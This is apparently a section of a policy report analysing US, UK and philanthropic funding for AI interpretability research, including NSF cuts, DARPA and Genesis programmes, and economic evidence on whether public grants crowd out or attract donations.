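Some large programmes have ended, including DARPA's XAI. The illustrative $88 million for its contracts, spread over four years, would come to $22 million a year, more than twice the current wide count.

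### Compared with philanthropy

Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, its main funder, supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. That is more than the wide count, but it includes research unrelated to interpretability. It also counts grants made in one year, whereas the public figures spread each award over its lifetime.

More recently, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research had a budget of roughly $40 million. The funder did not promise to divide this evenly among the call's 21 research areas, but an even split would have given the five that generally count as interpretability about $9.5 million, more than twice the narrow count for all the public programmes.

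Since then, the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has grown much faster than the public programmes. It committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, and less than 3% of that would match the wide count. Philanthropy therefore probably spends more on interpretability now than these public programmes do. Whether it spends more than governments as a whole depends mainly on how much of the NSF's $700 million goes to interpretability, which is unknown.

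### The Genesis Mission and AI for science

The most striking figures for American public spending on AI have little to do with understanding how AI works. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* set out commitments to a national programme that applies AI to science. More than 15 federal agencies are contributing money, data or facilities. One project will use the Department of Energy's supercomputers to train models on data about hundreds of rare cancer types to study childhood cancer. Other projects will use AI to predict when buildings need maintenance or to help manage the electricity grid.

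The Department of Energy selected 278 projects to share up to $5 billion, according to Skinner (2026). The University of Washington, which leads one of the projects, reports that twelve second-phase awards totaled $159 million. The average award, about $13 million, is larger than the wide count for a full year.

Some Genesis teams may do interpretability research as part of their work. If a model correctly predicts which tumours will respond to a drug, biologists will want to know what its predictions are based on, and examining its internal features is one way to find out. But the programme will judge such a team by its contribution to medicine, and the budget will probably not show how much the team spent on interpretability.

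The Department of War's budgets show a similar contrast. MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative* reports that the department expects to put more than $200 million into Genesis in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. The two-year total is nearly 40 times AI Forge's announced value.

### Cancelled grants

NSF grants became less dependable in 2025. Before then, a university could normally expect to receive the full grant unless the project went badly wrong. Griffin (2026), in *Congress Approved $8.75 Billion for NSF*, reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion.

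Granted AI, the company that published Griffin's article, gives a different total elsewhere. Citing Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks cancelled research funding, it reports that nearly 2,000 NSF grants worth $700 million were still terminated or frozen in March 2026. The lower value might cover only the money that researchers had not yet spent. The figures combine every field of science, so they don't show how much interpretability research the NSF cancelled.

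A grant is worth less if the researcher can't rely on it, even if it is never cut. A professor who wants to train a doctoral student in interpretability has to promise several years of support. If the grant could end after the second year, the professor may hire nobody or choose a project that would produce results quickly.

### Does Congress protect the NSF's budget?

Congress decides how much each agency may spend in each fiscal year, which begins in October. It has resisted the administration's proposals to cut the NSF's budget, as the table shows.

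| Fiscal year | Stage | NSF budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Senate committee's proposal | $9.0 billion |
| 2026 | Enacted | $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | President's request | About $3.96 billion |
| 2027 | House committee's proposal | $7.0 billion |
| 2027 | Senate committee's proposal | About $8.8 billion |

The figure for the 2026 proposal comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Most of the other figures come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* confirms the last row. By mid-November 2026, Congress had not settled the 2027 budget, and a temporary law was keeping spending at the 2026 level until 11 December.

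The president's request would cut the NSF by 55%, but AI would lose less funding than other subjects. Stand Up for Science reports that the administration planned to concentrate the remaining money on AI, quantum technology and the Genesis Mission, while closing the directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. Psychologists who study whether explanations help people would therefore be at greater risk of losing funding than mechanistic researchers, who might still be reasonably well funded.

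### Money that Congress approved but researchers didn't get

Congress's support has not been enough to keep grants flowing. In October 2026, Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that the NSF had withheld $1.4 billion over the previous year, about a fifth of its main research budget. Griffin gives the same figure for the grants terminated earlier, but the match is a coincidence. Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026) had already reported, with nine days left in the fiscal year, that the agency was more than $1 billion behind on grants.

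Researchers have noticed the difference mainly in the number of new grants. The NSF funded about 11,000 new research projects in 2024 and 8,800 in 2025, according to Briefly's *Science*, a summary of the journal's reporting. The expected total for 2026 is about 6,100, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Nature* article. That would be 46% below the average for 2021 to 2024 and the lowest in more than 40 years.

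The money may eventually return to science in a different form. An anonymous NSF employee told *Nature* that most of a $1 billion reserve was for a programme of major research challenges in fields such as AI and advanced materials. Mervis reports in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that the agency cut hundreds of basic science programmes by 20% to 30% or more, though its overall budget had fallen by only 3%. Mervis's sources suspected that the agency was saving money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion scheme that would give large sums to perhaps half a dozen independent teams. The NSF had not confirmed this.

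If the sources are right, AI as a whole could gain from the change while most interpretability groups lose. A large team with engineers and a product plan might win an X-Lab, but two professors and their students would be much better suited to the ordinary grants that the NSF is cutting.

Congress had tried to prevent this sort of transfer. According to Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets*, the 2026 budget law barred the NSF from cutting any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level, and the agency appeared to be defying it. In its latest proposal, the Senate committee objects to the breach and would require the NSF to announce funding opportunities on time, but such rules are useful only if the administration follows them.

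The NSF's leadership has also been unstable. The University of Washington reports that the administration fired the National Science Board, which oversees the agency, and that the nomination of a new director has been stalled since March. The White House budget office has also proposed rules that would give political appointees more influence over some grants, but Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that the temporary budget law stops the office from finalising them before 11 December.

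### Paying for the whole grant at once

The number of new grants has fallen partly because the NSF changed how it pays for them. It used to pay for many projects in annual instalments, but *Nature* reports that it now pays for most new grants in full at the start. It has also been paying off the remaining instalments on older grants. Both practices reduce the number of new grants even if total spending stays the same.

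A hypothetical programme has $10 million a year and funds five-year projects that cost $1 million each. Under the old system, it starts ten projects every year and pays each one $200,000 a year. It therefore supports 50 projects at a time, and $8 million of its annual budget goes to projects begun in earlier years.

If the programme started paying for new projects in full but continued to pay the old ones in instalments, it would still owe $8 million in the first year. The remaining $2 million would fund two new projects instead of ten. As the old projects finished, it could start four the next year, then six, then eight, and ten again in the fifth year. Paying off the old projects early would make the initial shortage worse.

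Researchers who win a grant under the new system may be safer, because their later funding no longer depends on the next budget. The NSF had committed about $6.2 million of NDIF's $9 million by August 2025, and paying the rest early could help the project by removing one source of uncertainty before 2028. The NSF could still terminate the grant, as it has done with others. First-time applicants face several years of fewer grants.

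The change can't explain the whole decline, because the NSF has also held back money. It is too early to tell how much of it will be temporary.

### Access to public computing

Computing time can be as useful as cash to an interpretability team. The main federal program for sharing it is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which also supports NDIF. The NSF launched a NAIRR pilot in 2024 to give researchers and teachers computing power and datasets, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

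The NSF has since announced an operations centre for NAIRR, which suggests it intends to keep the scheme going. But the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish NAIRR in law, had not passed by January 2026, though the committee approved an earlier version in 2024. Without that law, the scheme depends more on the agency's priorities and on annual budgets. A team planning a two-year study of a 400-billion-weight model would want to know it could still get the hardware in the second year.

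In August 2026, the NSF announced a $100 million programme for regional AI infrastructure hubs, which will add to public computing and bring together universities, companies, philanthropies and state and local governments. The programme's stated purpose is AI-enabled science. Interpretability researchers may be able to use the hubs, but they will have to compete with biologists and physicists whose work fits that purpose more obviously.

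Public money also helps produce models that outsiders can study. The committee reports that the NSF is contributing $75 million, and the chip company Nvidia $77 million, to open AI models for science from the Allen Institute for AI. The estimate excludes this money because the models are for scientists in general. But the NSF's share is more than eight times the NDIF award, and interpretability researchers could benefit from it for years.

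### How long do applicants wait?

Public funders have generally taken months to approve grants, while a philanthropy can approve one in days. Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, though that was presumably an exception, and a stranger applying to an open call would expect to wait longer. The Alignment Project opened in late July 2025 and announced its awards in February 2026, which is fairly quick for a competition with more than 800 applications.

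AI Forge's projects are meant to last one year, but the programme itself has moved slowly. The White House recommended it in July 2025, and GovSignals still listed no active projects 13 months later. In late November 2026, the programme's home page still gave 23 October as the publication date for the next schedule. Teams invited to Pitch Day have to pay for their own travel.

Staff shortages may add to the delays at the NSF. Granted AI reports that federal science agencies lost about a fifth of their administrative staff in 2025, including people who manage grants. In 2026, NSF staff had to recommend new awards by 3 August for the awards to be made before the fiscal year ended on 30 September. A slow review in July could therefore push a project into the next year's uncertain budget.

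Funding delays matter more in this field than in many others because open-weight models improve so quickly that a proposal to study the best one available could be out of date before the money arrives. Applicants can reduce that risk by basing their proposals on a method instead of a particular model, which UK AISI encourages with its questions about future systems.

### The risks of relying on donors

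Philanthropic funding is faster than government funding, but it depends on far fewer people. A change in the wealth or interests of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donors, could affect much of the field. Congress can restore money that a president wants to cut, but nobody outside a foundation can overrule its donors.

AI safety researchers have already lost a major donor. The FTX Future Fund, financed largely by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, promised grants to many of them in 2022. When his exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its commitments.

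A change in a funder's strategy is a more common risk. In 2025, a researcher studying toy models could have applied to Open Philanthropy's call. The closest equivalent the following year, from Schmidt Sciences, required a link to deception. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, nearly half as much as it had committed to its whole AI safety, security and fieldbuilding portfolio in 2025. The grant gives Resolution unusual security, but it doesn't help an academic who works on something else.

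Coefficient Giving has opened its funds to other donors to broaden its sources of money. If that works, the field will depend less on one couple's fortune. However, donors who share the same advisers may change their minds together, so adding donors could leave the funding not much more stable.

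## Does public money add to philanthropic money or replace it?

Nobody seems to have measured how philanthropic funders of interpretability respond when a government starts paying for the same research. In some economic studies of charities and universities, donors give almost a dollar less for every public dollar, and in others they give slightly more. Cases from AI research look more like partnership than replacement, but they don't show what donors would have done without the public money.

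The crowd-out rate, c, is the amount of philanthropic money that donors withdraw for each dollar of public money. If a government spends G, donors withdraw cG, so total funding rises by:

G − cG = (1 − c)G

If c is negative, donors give more because of the public money, an effect called crowding in. The table shows the effect of $40 million, the announced value of AI Forge, at four rates.

| Crowd-out rate | Change in philanthropic money | Total added |
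|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $40 million |
| 0.25 | $10 million less | $30 million |
| 0.75 | $30 million less | $10 million |
| −0.25 | $10 million more | $50 million |

Public money can displace only what donors would otherwise have given, which limits c, the philanthropic dollars displaced per public dollar. If philanthropies would have spent $10 million on the same research over the same period, $40 million of public money can displace at most $10 million, so c can't exceed 0.25.

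The formula also holds only if the whole grant goes to the field. If only a share s of a programme pays for interpretability, the programme adds (s − c)G to interpretability funding, where c is now the interpretability money that donors withdraw, as a fraction of G. For AI Forge, s might be about a quarter. If donors responded to the $40 million programme by withdrawing $4 million from interpretability, the field would gain $6 million. If they withdrew more than $10 million, it would have less money than before.

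### Charities that win government grants

Economic theory starts with donors who care only about how much a charity has to spend. If taxpayers give a food bank $30,000, these donors together cut their own gifts by $30,000, so c is 1. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) explains why real donors may behave differently. Some enjoy giving (economists call this "warm glow") or want other people to see them give, and a tax-funded grant provides neither benefit.

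The extent to which government money replaces private giving is hard to measure because the same events can affect how much both governments and donors give. After an earthquake, both give more to the Red Cross, so it can look as if the government's money attracted the donations. Abigail Payne allowed for this problem in a 1998 study and found that private giving fell by about half the amount of the government's grants.

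Payne and James Andreoni then asked whether donors were responsible for the fall. In *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2003), they found that arts and social service organisations cut their fundraising significantly after receiving grants. Their larger study, *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011), used the tax filings of about 8,000 American charities from 1985 to 2002.

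*Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities* (Gorman, 2011) summarises the results. For every $1,000 in government grants, a charity spent $141 less on fundraising and received $757 less in private donations, so the crowding-out rate, c, was about 0.76. Each dollar of fundraising had brought in more than $5. Including the savings on fundraising, the charity was only about $385 better off.

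Reduced fundraising explained at least 70% of the crowding out. For some groups of charities it explained more than 100%, so donors would have given slightly more than before if the charities had kept asking. Andreoni suggests that many charities set a target for the year and stop fundraising once they reach it. They also have a reason to keep fundraising costs low, because watchdogs judge them on those costs.

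Andreoni and Payne's *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada* found crowding out of close to 100%, meaning that private contributions to charities fell by almost as much as government funding rose. Direct gifts from individuals held steady or even rose, but income from fundraising events such as gala dinners fell, as did gifts from other charities. The fall in gifts from other charities is the most relevant result for interpretability, because a foundation is more like a charity that makes grants than a person who attends a fundraising event.

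A British study suggests the opposite. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith examined more than 5,000 applications for large National Lottery grants made between 2002 and 2005. A panel scored each application before choosing the winners, so the researchers could compare winners and losers with similar scores. If a winner's other income rose by £50,000 and a similar loser's rose by £20,000, the £30,000 difference would be an estimate of how much other income the grant attracted.

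Andreoni reports that the lottery grants did not fully crowd out charities' other income, and found evidence that they increased it. The evidence was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million, and the benefit lasted well beyond the year of the award. The grants typically paid for distinct projects that extended a charity's work. A new interpretability group with its first public grant is in a similar position.

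None of these studies can give us a value of c for interpretability, partly because they measured donations only to the organisation that won the grant. A professor who wins $1 million from the NSF may be too busy to apply to Coefficient Giving, much as a charity that wins a grant may stop holding fundraising dinners. But Coefficient Giving could then give the same money to another interpretability group, so the NSF grant would crowd out philanthropy at the professor's laboratory without reducing it across the field.

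In a field with a few large donors, one foundation's decision can determine whether public money adds to philanthropic money or replaces it, and an average across thousands of charities is a poor guide to what that foundation will do. Professional funders also have staff who follow government programmes and ask what an extra dollar would achieve, so they may behave more like the donor in the theory than most people do.

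### Federal money at universities

Research on university funding is closer to the subject. In *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016) used an NSF survey of who pays for research in each field at American universities. They followed 3,460 science fields, roughly equivalent to departments, at 266 universities from 2010 to 2014.

The researchers looked at changes within each department, so that permanent differences between departments, such as reputation, would not affect the result. They also used each department's past funding to predict its current federal funding, which reduces the influence of events that affect several funders in the same year. When federal funding rose by 1%, nonprofit funding rose by 0.411% on average, industry funding by 0.468%, and state and local funding by 0.217%.

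These percentages make the effect look larger than it is, because nonprofits provide much less money than the federal government. If F is a department's federal funding, N is its nonprofit funding, and e is the percentage rise in N for each 1% rise in F, then:

c = −e × N ÷ F

Life science departments at public universities each received about $22.4 million in federal funding and $2.4 million from nonprofits. An extra $224,000 in federal funding was associated with about $12,800 more from nonprofits, so c was about −0.06. At private universities, an extra $433,000 in federal funding was associated with about $35,000 more from nonprofits, so c was about −0.08. At those rates, $40 million of public money would attract between $2 million and $3 million from nonprofits.

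The results for computer science are less clear. Lanahan and colleagues found no consistent effect for mathematics and computer science as a whole, but among the departments with the most research spending, a 1% rise in federal funding was associated with a 1.06% rise in nonprofit funding. They describe this as better than a one-to-one return, which is true only of the percentages. The federal government supplied 74% of research funding in these subjects. If nonprofits supplied 5%, about their average across all sciences, each additional federal dollar would have come with only about 7 cents of nonprofit money.

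Lanahan and colleagues don't claim that federal money caused the increases. A department that hires a brilliant researcher may attract money from both the NSF and a foundation in the same year, which is similar to the Red Cross problem. Their model also failed a standard check on whether past funding was a suitable predictor, although they point out that the check is unreliable for models like theirs. The paper discloses that Feldman worked at the NSF.

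*Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* tries to estimate cause and effect, and finds that an extra dollar of federal money leads to $0.33 more from all other sources, including state governments. The increase was larger at lower-ranked universities and those that had received little funding before, which suggests that other funders treat a federal grant as a sign of quality. A little-known interpretability group might benefit in this way, but Coefficient Giving already knows that Bau's laboratory is good and has little need of an NSF grant as evidence.

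These results give reason to doubt that public money usually drives nonprofits away from university research. But life science departments can approach many medical charities and companies, so if one stops funding them, others may continue, while interpretability researchers have far fewer potential funders.

### The NSF programme that Open Philanthropy helped to pay for

In February 2023, the NSF invited proposals for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The NSF planned to spend $20 million over two rounds, with about nine awards in each. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF for the programme. The $20 million probably included that grant, in which case the NSF was adding three dollars to each philanthropic dollar.

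NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, reflected some of Open Philanthropy's concerns. It listed "competently achieving unintended objectives," which is close to a definition of misalignment, among the failures researchers should prevent. It also excluded projects that would improve safety only by making a system more accurate at ordinary tasks.

Interpretability was a small part of the call, which said that safety might "in some instances" require researchers to interpret a model's internal logic and find faults that black-box tests would miss. Every proposal also had to define safety precisely and give rigorous evidence that the system met the definition. That requirement suits work on a drone controller much better than an exploratory study of a language model.

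The first round awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Mallon (2023) had described two of them by that December in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*. The projects covered subjects such as power grids, self-driving cars and robots that learn by trial and error, and at least two dealt with generative AI. None of the NSF's published summaries mentions interpretability, but they are only a sentence or two long, so some projects may have included a little interpretability work.

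At least three more awards came from the second round. Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, describes an $800,000 project at the University of Illinois to measure how often language models contradict themselves or make things up. The measures use only a model's output. The team also plans to retrain open-weight models to behave better. Retraining changes the models' weights, but if that counted as interpretability, so would almost any attempt to improve a model.

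CPS-VO, a website for researchers who work on computer-controlled physical systems, lists the other two projects, which run from October 2024 to September 2027. One combines different ways for machines to learn to control things. The other is about "whitebox" testing of self-driving vehicles, which may involve examining the networks inside them. None of the projects is confirmed to be interpretability research, though the whitebox project may be.

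In February 2025, the grant winners met other AI safety researchers at a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that most of the winners had backgrounds in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that software works correctly). It recommends future research on interpretability because knowing which circuits lead to harmful behaviour could help people defend a model. It also warns that attackers could use the same knowledge, and that some studies have been limited to toy examples.

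There has been no third round, and the NSF now lists the programme as archived. The call covered only two years, so this does not necessarily mean that anyone considered it a failure.

Open Philanthropy gave up much of its control in this partnership. The NSF ran the reviews and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe and read the reviewers' anonymous comments, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. This protected the NSF's independence, but it also prevented the donor from moving money towards interpretability when the applications focused on other topics. By contrast, Open Philanthropy ran its 2025 call for technical safety research itself and made interpretability a large part of it.

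The case shows that a philanthropy can persuade a government agency to share the cost of AI safety research. It doesn't show how much of the NSF's roughly $15 million was new money, because the agency might have funded many of the same researchers through its other programmes. It also can't be used to estimate c, because the donor may have influenced the government rather than the other way round. The partnership may even have reduced funding for interpretability. If Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent a fifth of its $5 million on model internals, that research lost $1 million.

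### Who attracted whom to the Alignment Project?

The Alignment Project grew from £15 million to £27 million, with £5.6 million of the increase coming from OpenAI. That looks like crowding in.

If OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution counts as philanthropy and all of the original £15 million counts as public money, c depends on what OpenAI would otherwise have done. If it would have spent nothing on outside alignment research, c was −5.6 ÷ 15, or about −0.37. If it would have given the same amount to an independent foundation, c was zero, and the British government only changed who distributed the money. Some of the original £15 million was actually private, which makes the calculation even rougher.

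A pooled fund can attract money by saving donors work. UK AISI had recruited reviewers and shortlisted proposals before OpenAI joined, so the company could support outside research without running its own competition. But a donor who joins a pool may stop running a separate programme, and the fund's announcements would not show that.

The move of UK AISI researchers to Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds, is even harder to classify. It can be read as public money helping to build a team that a donor then wanted to expand, or as philanthropy crowding out the government by backing people the government depended on. Most of this team's work is not interpretability in any case.

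### One researcher and his funders

The acknowledgements in David Bau's papers give a longer history of who funded his work. Public agencies helped pay for the two earliest papers here, the dissection studies of image networks.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) lists both philanthropic and government funders in its acknowledgements. Open Philanthropy, a donor worried about misalignment, supported Bau and two co-authors through an "AI Alignment grant". DARPA funded the same experiments through its XAI programme, which was meant to explain AI to military users, and through another programme called SAIL-ON. One of the co-authors had support from the Israel Science Foundation and the Azrieli Foundation.

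*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) repeated the approach on a language model with a different design. Open Philanthropy supported Bau and one colleague, an NSF fellowship supported another, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, shared its computers. The table lists these papers in order, along with the dissection studies and the main paper on NNsight, NDIF's software.

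| Year | Paper | Funders named |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | *Network Dissection* | NSF, a Defense Department fellowship and others |
| 2018 | *GAN Dissection* | DARPA's XAI programme, NSF, and a laboratory run by MIT and IBM |
| 2022 | *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* | Open Philanthropy, DARPA, Israel Science Foundation, Azrieli Foundation |
| 2024 | *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* | Open Philanthropy, NSF, Center for AI Safety |
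| 2024 | *NNsight and NDIF* | NSF and Open Philanthropy |

Public funders came first, and Open Philanthropy joined later. This fits the idea that public grants help researchers prove themselves to donors, but Open Philanthropy may simply have read the papers and liked them, regardless of who had funded them. It may also have partly been replacing public money that was about to run out, since DARPA's XAI programme ended in 2021.

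Philanthropy may in turn have helped Bau win public money. The Mamba paper used a test version of NNsight in April 2024, so the software already existed when the NSF's award for NDIF began on 1 May. Open Philanthropy was supporting Bau by then, and the NSF could judge a working prototype.

The more recent funding of Yonatan Belinkov, who has worked with Bau on several projects, is also evidence against complete crowding out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) acknowledges his European grant, Control-LM, and eight other funders, including DARPA, the US Army's research laboratory, Hyundai and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving supported four of the researchers, apparently including Belinkov, so a large public grant evidently didn't end his philanthropic support straight away.

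Acknowledgements don't list amounts, though. If Open Philanthropy had halved its support for Bau after the NSF's award, the acknowledgements in the NNsight paper could have read the same. A grant can also appear in papers for years after the donor approved it, so Coefficient Giving may have decided to fund Belinkov before he won the European money. Bau and Belinkov are also two of the field's most successful researchers, and donors may treat someone less well known quite differently.

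### Why public money might attract donors

A government can pay for things that make private grants more useful, and NDIF is the clearest example. Suppose a foundation has $1 million for studies of very large models, and each study costs $100,000 for a researcher and $100,000 for hardware. The foundation can afford five studies, or ten if researchers can use NDIF's computers for free. It may increase its budget because the field is now a better use of its money. But it could also fund the original five studies and save $500,000, so making grants more productive doesn't guarantee an increase in private funding.

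The 2024 Mamba paper shows how different kinds of support can fit together. NSF fellowships pay individual doctoral students, which builds a field slowly, while a donor can support the group around a student or lend it computers. Each form of support is of little use to a student without the other.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that the government has knowledge private funders lack. Its memo proposes that federal agencies look for national security weaknesses in AI systems, then work with companies and interpretability groups to find the causes and fix them. A donor who pays researchers to study how a prompt gets around a model's safeguards can't tell them which failures would matter most to an intelligence agency.

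The memo also makes a more general case for federal investment. It cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that researchers may need five to ten years to understand models reliably, and a forecast that AI could match people's general abilities as early as 2027. If both were right, governments would have to choose between using powerful systems they didn't understand and falling behind countries that used them. The memo recommends that the White House make interpretability a "strategic priority" in its national plan for AI research, so that agencies would include it in the budgets they send to Congress.

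Like DARPA, the memo and the NSF workshop report argue that companies neglect research that is hard to profit from. That is a good reason for someone other than a company to pay for it, but a foundation could do so instead of the government. To establish that government money adds to the total, its supporters also need to show that donors can't or won't fund the same research.

### Donors who look for neglected fields

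Coefficient Giving's preference for neglected causes makes sense if an extra dollar does more there. Suppose every doubling of an area's funding produces about the same progress. Going from $10 million to $20 million a year then achieves about as much as going from $20 million to $40 million, so the next dollar achieves about twice as much when the field has $10 million as when it has $20 million.

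A donor might give to interpretability until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. If that point comes when total funding reaches $20 million a year, the donor gives $20 million if the government gives nothing, and $12 million if the government gives $8 million. This is a sensible response, and it makes the crowd-out rate 1, as in the simplest economic theory.

The donor can spend the $8 million on biosecurity or another part of AI safety, so the public money has still paid for something extra, though not in interpretability. That would disappoint an agency that wants to increase interpretability research, but it might satisfy a taxpayer who cares about reducing risks in general.

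If donors stop funding this research because public money is available, and the NSF later cancels its grants, researchers could lose both sources of support. A foundation might come back, but it would first need to notice the gap, and by then some students would have found other work. The NSF's cuts since 2025 give donors reason to hesitate before treating a public grant as a permanent replacement for their own funding.

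Coefficient Giving has shown little sign of withdrawing so far. Its total commitments to AI safety grew quickly while DARPA and UK AISI were starting programmes. But rapid progress in AI has probably made both governments and donors more willing to spend, so philanthropic spending might have grown even faster without the public programmes. The totals also cover much more than interpretability, so funding for interpretability could have fallen even as the totals grew.

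### Too small or too different to matter

Donors may not respond at all to existing public programmes. The programmes with published budgets provide only about $4 million a year for research on model internals. A funder as large as Coefficient Giving could easily ignore that amount when setting its overall budget, though perhaps not when deciding how much to give to interpretability.

Donors are even less likely to respond to public funding when its aims differ from theirs. A donor worried about deceptive models has no reason to cut its grants because DARPA wants explanations for helicopter technicians. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report*, the NSF and philanthropies have often worked separately, with the NSF focusing on basic research and the philanthropies on social impact and building up fields. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems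 program brought the two together, but most of its grants went to specialists in control and verification.

If this view is right, c is close to zero. But a programme that leaves donors' behaviour unchanged can still add nothing to interpretability if its own money goes elsewhere. The first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems spent $10.9 million and made no confirmed contribution to interpretability.

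Donors might also judge a programme by its name. If a foundation cut its interpretability grants by $2 million because of a $20 million government programme on AI safety, interpretability research would lose that money and might get none from the programme. Agencies could reduce this risk by publishing what each project studies.

This argument is weaker for NDIF, Bau and Belinkov, because public and philanthropic funders have supported the same people to do closely related work. Money from one could therefore replace money from the other. If crowding out happens in interpretability, it is most likely to happen at a few leading university groups.

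### How could anyone find out?

The British lottery study suggests a practical way to test whether public money adds to philanthropic money or replaces it. The Alignment Project turned down 41 teams that had passed the first stage. If UK AISI kept its reviewers' scores, economists could compare how much teams just above and just below the funding cutoff received from philanthropies over the next three years.

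If the unsuccessful teams received more philanthropic money, that would suggest that donors were filling gaps in public funding and that the public grants had replaced some philanthropic money. If the successful teams received more, their grants had probably helped them attract donors. But few applications would be close to the funding cutoff, and one very large philanthropic grant could distort the result. The comparison would also miss the effect on the field as a whole, because a donor that gave less to the successful teams might have given more to interpretability researchers who never applied.

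Economists could also check whether donors replace the money when the NSF cancels an interpretability group's grant for reasons unrelated to the group's work. This would show how donors respond to public cuts, but they may respond differently to new programmes. A foundation may feel obliged to support a student who has lost public funding, even if it would not have reduced its own grants when that funding began.

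Donors could help by recording their plans. For example, before DARPA names its AI Forge winners, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences could each write down how much they expect to spend on interpretability over the next two years, then later publish the figures and explain any changes. Plans change for many reasons, and a funder's account of its own motives is imperfect evidence, but it would be better than guessing from papers' acknowledgements.
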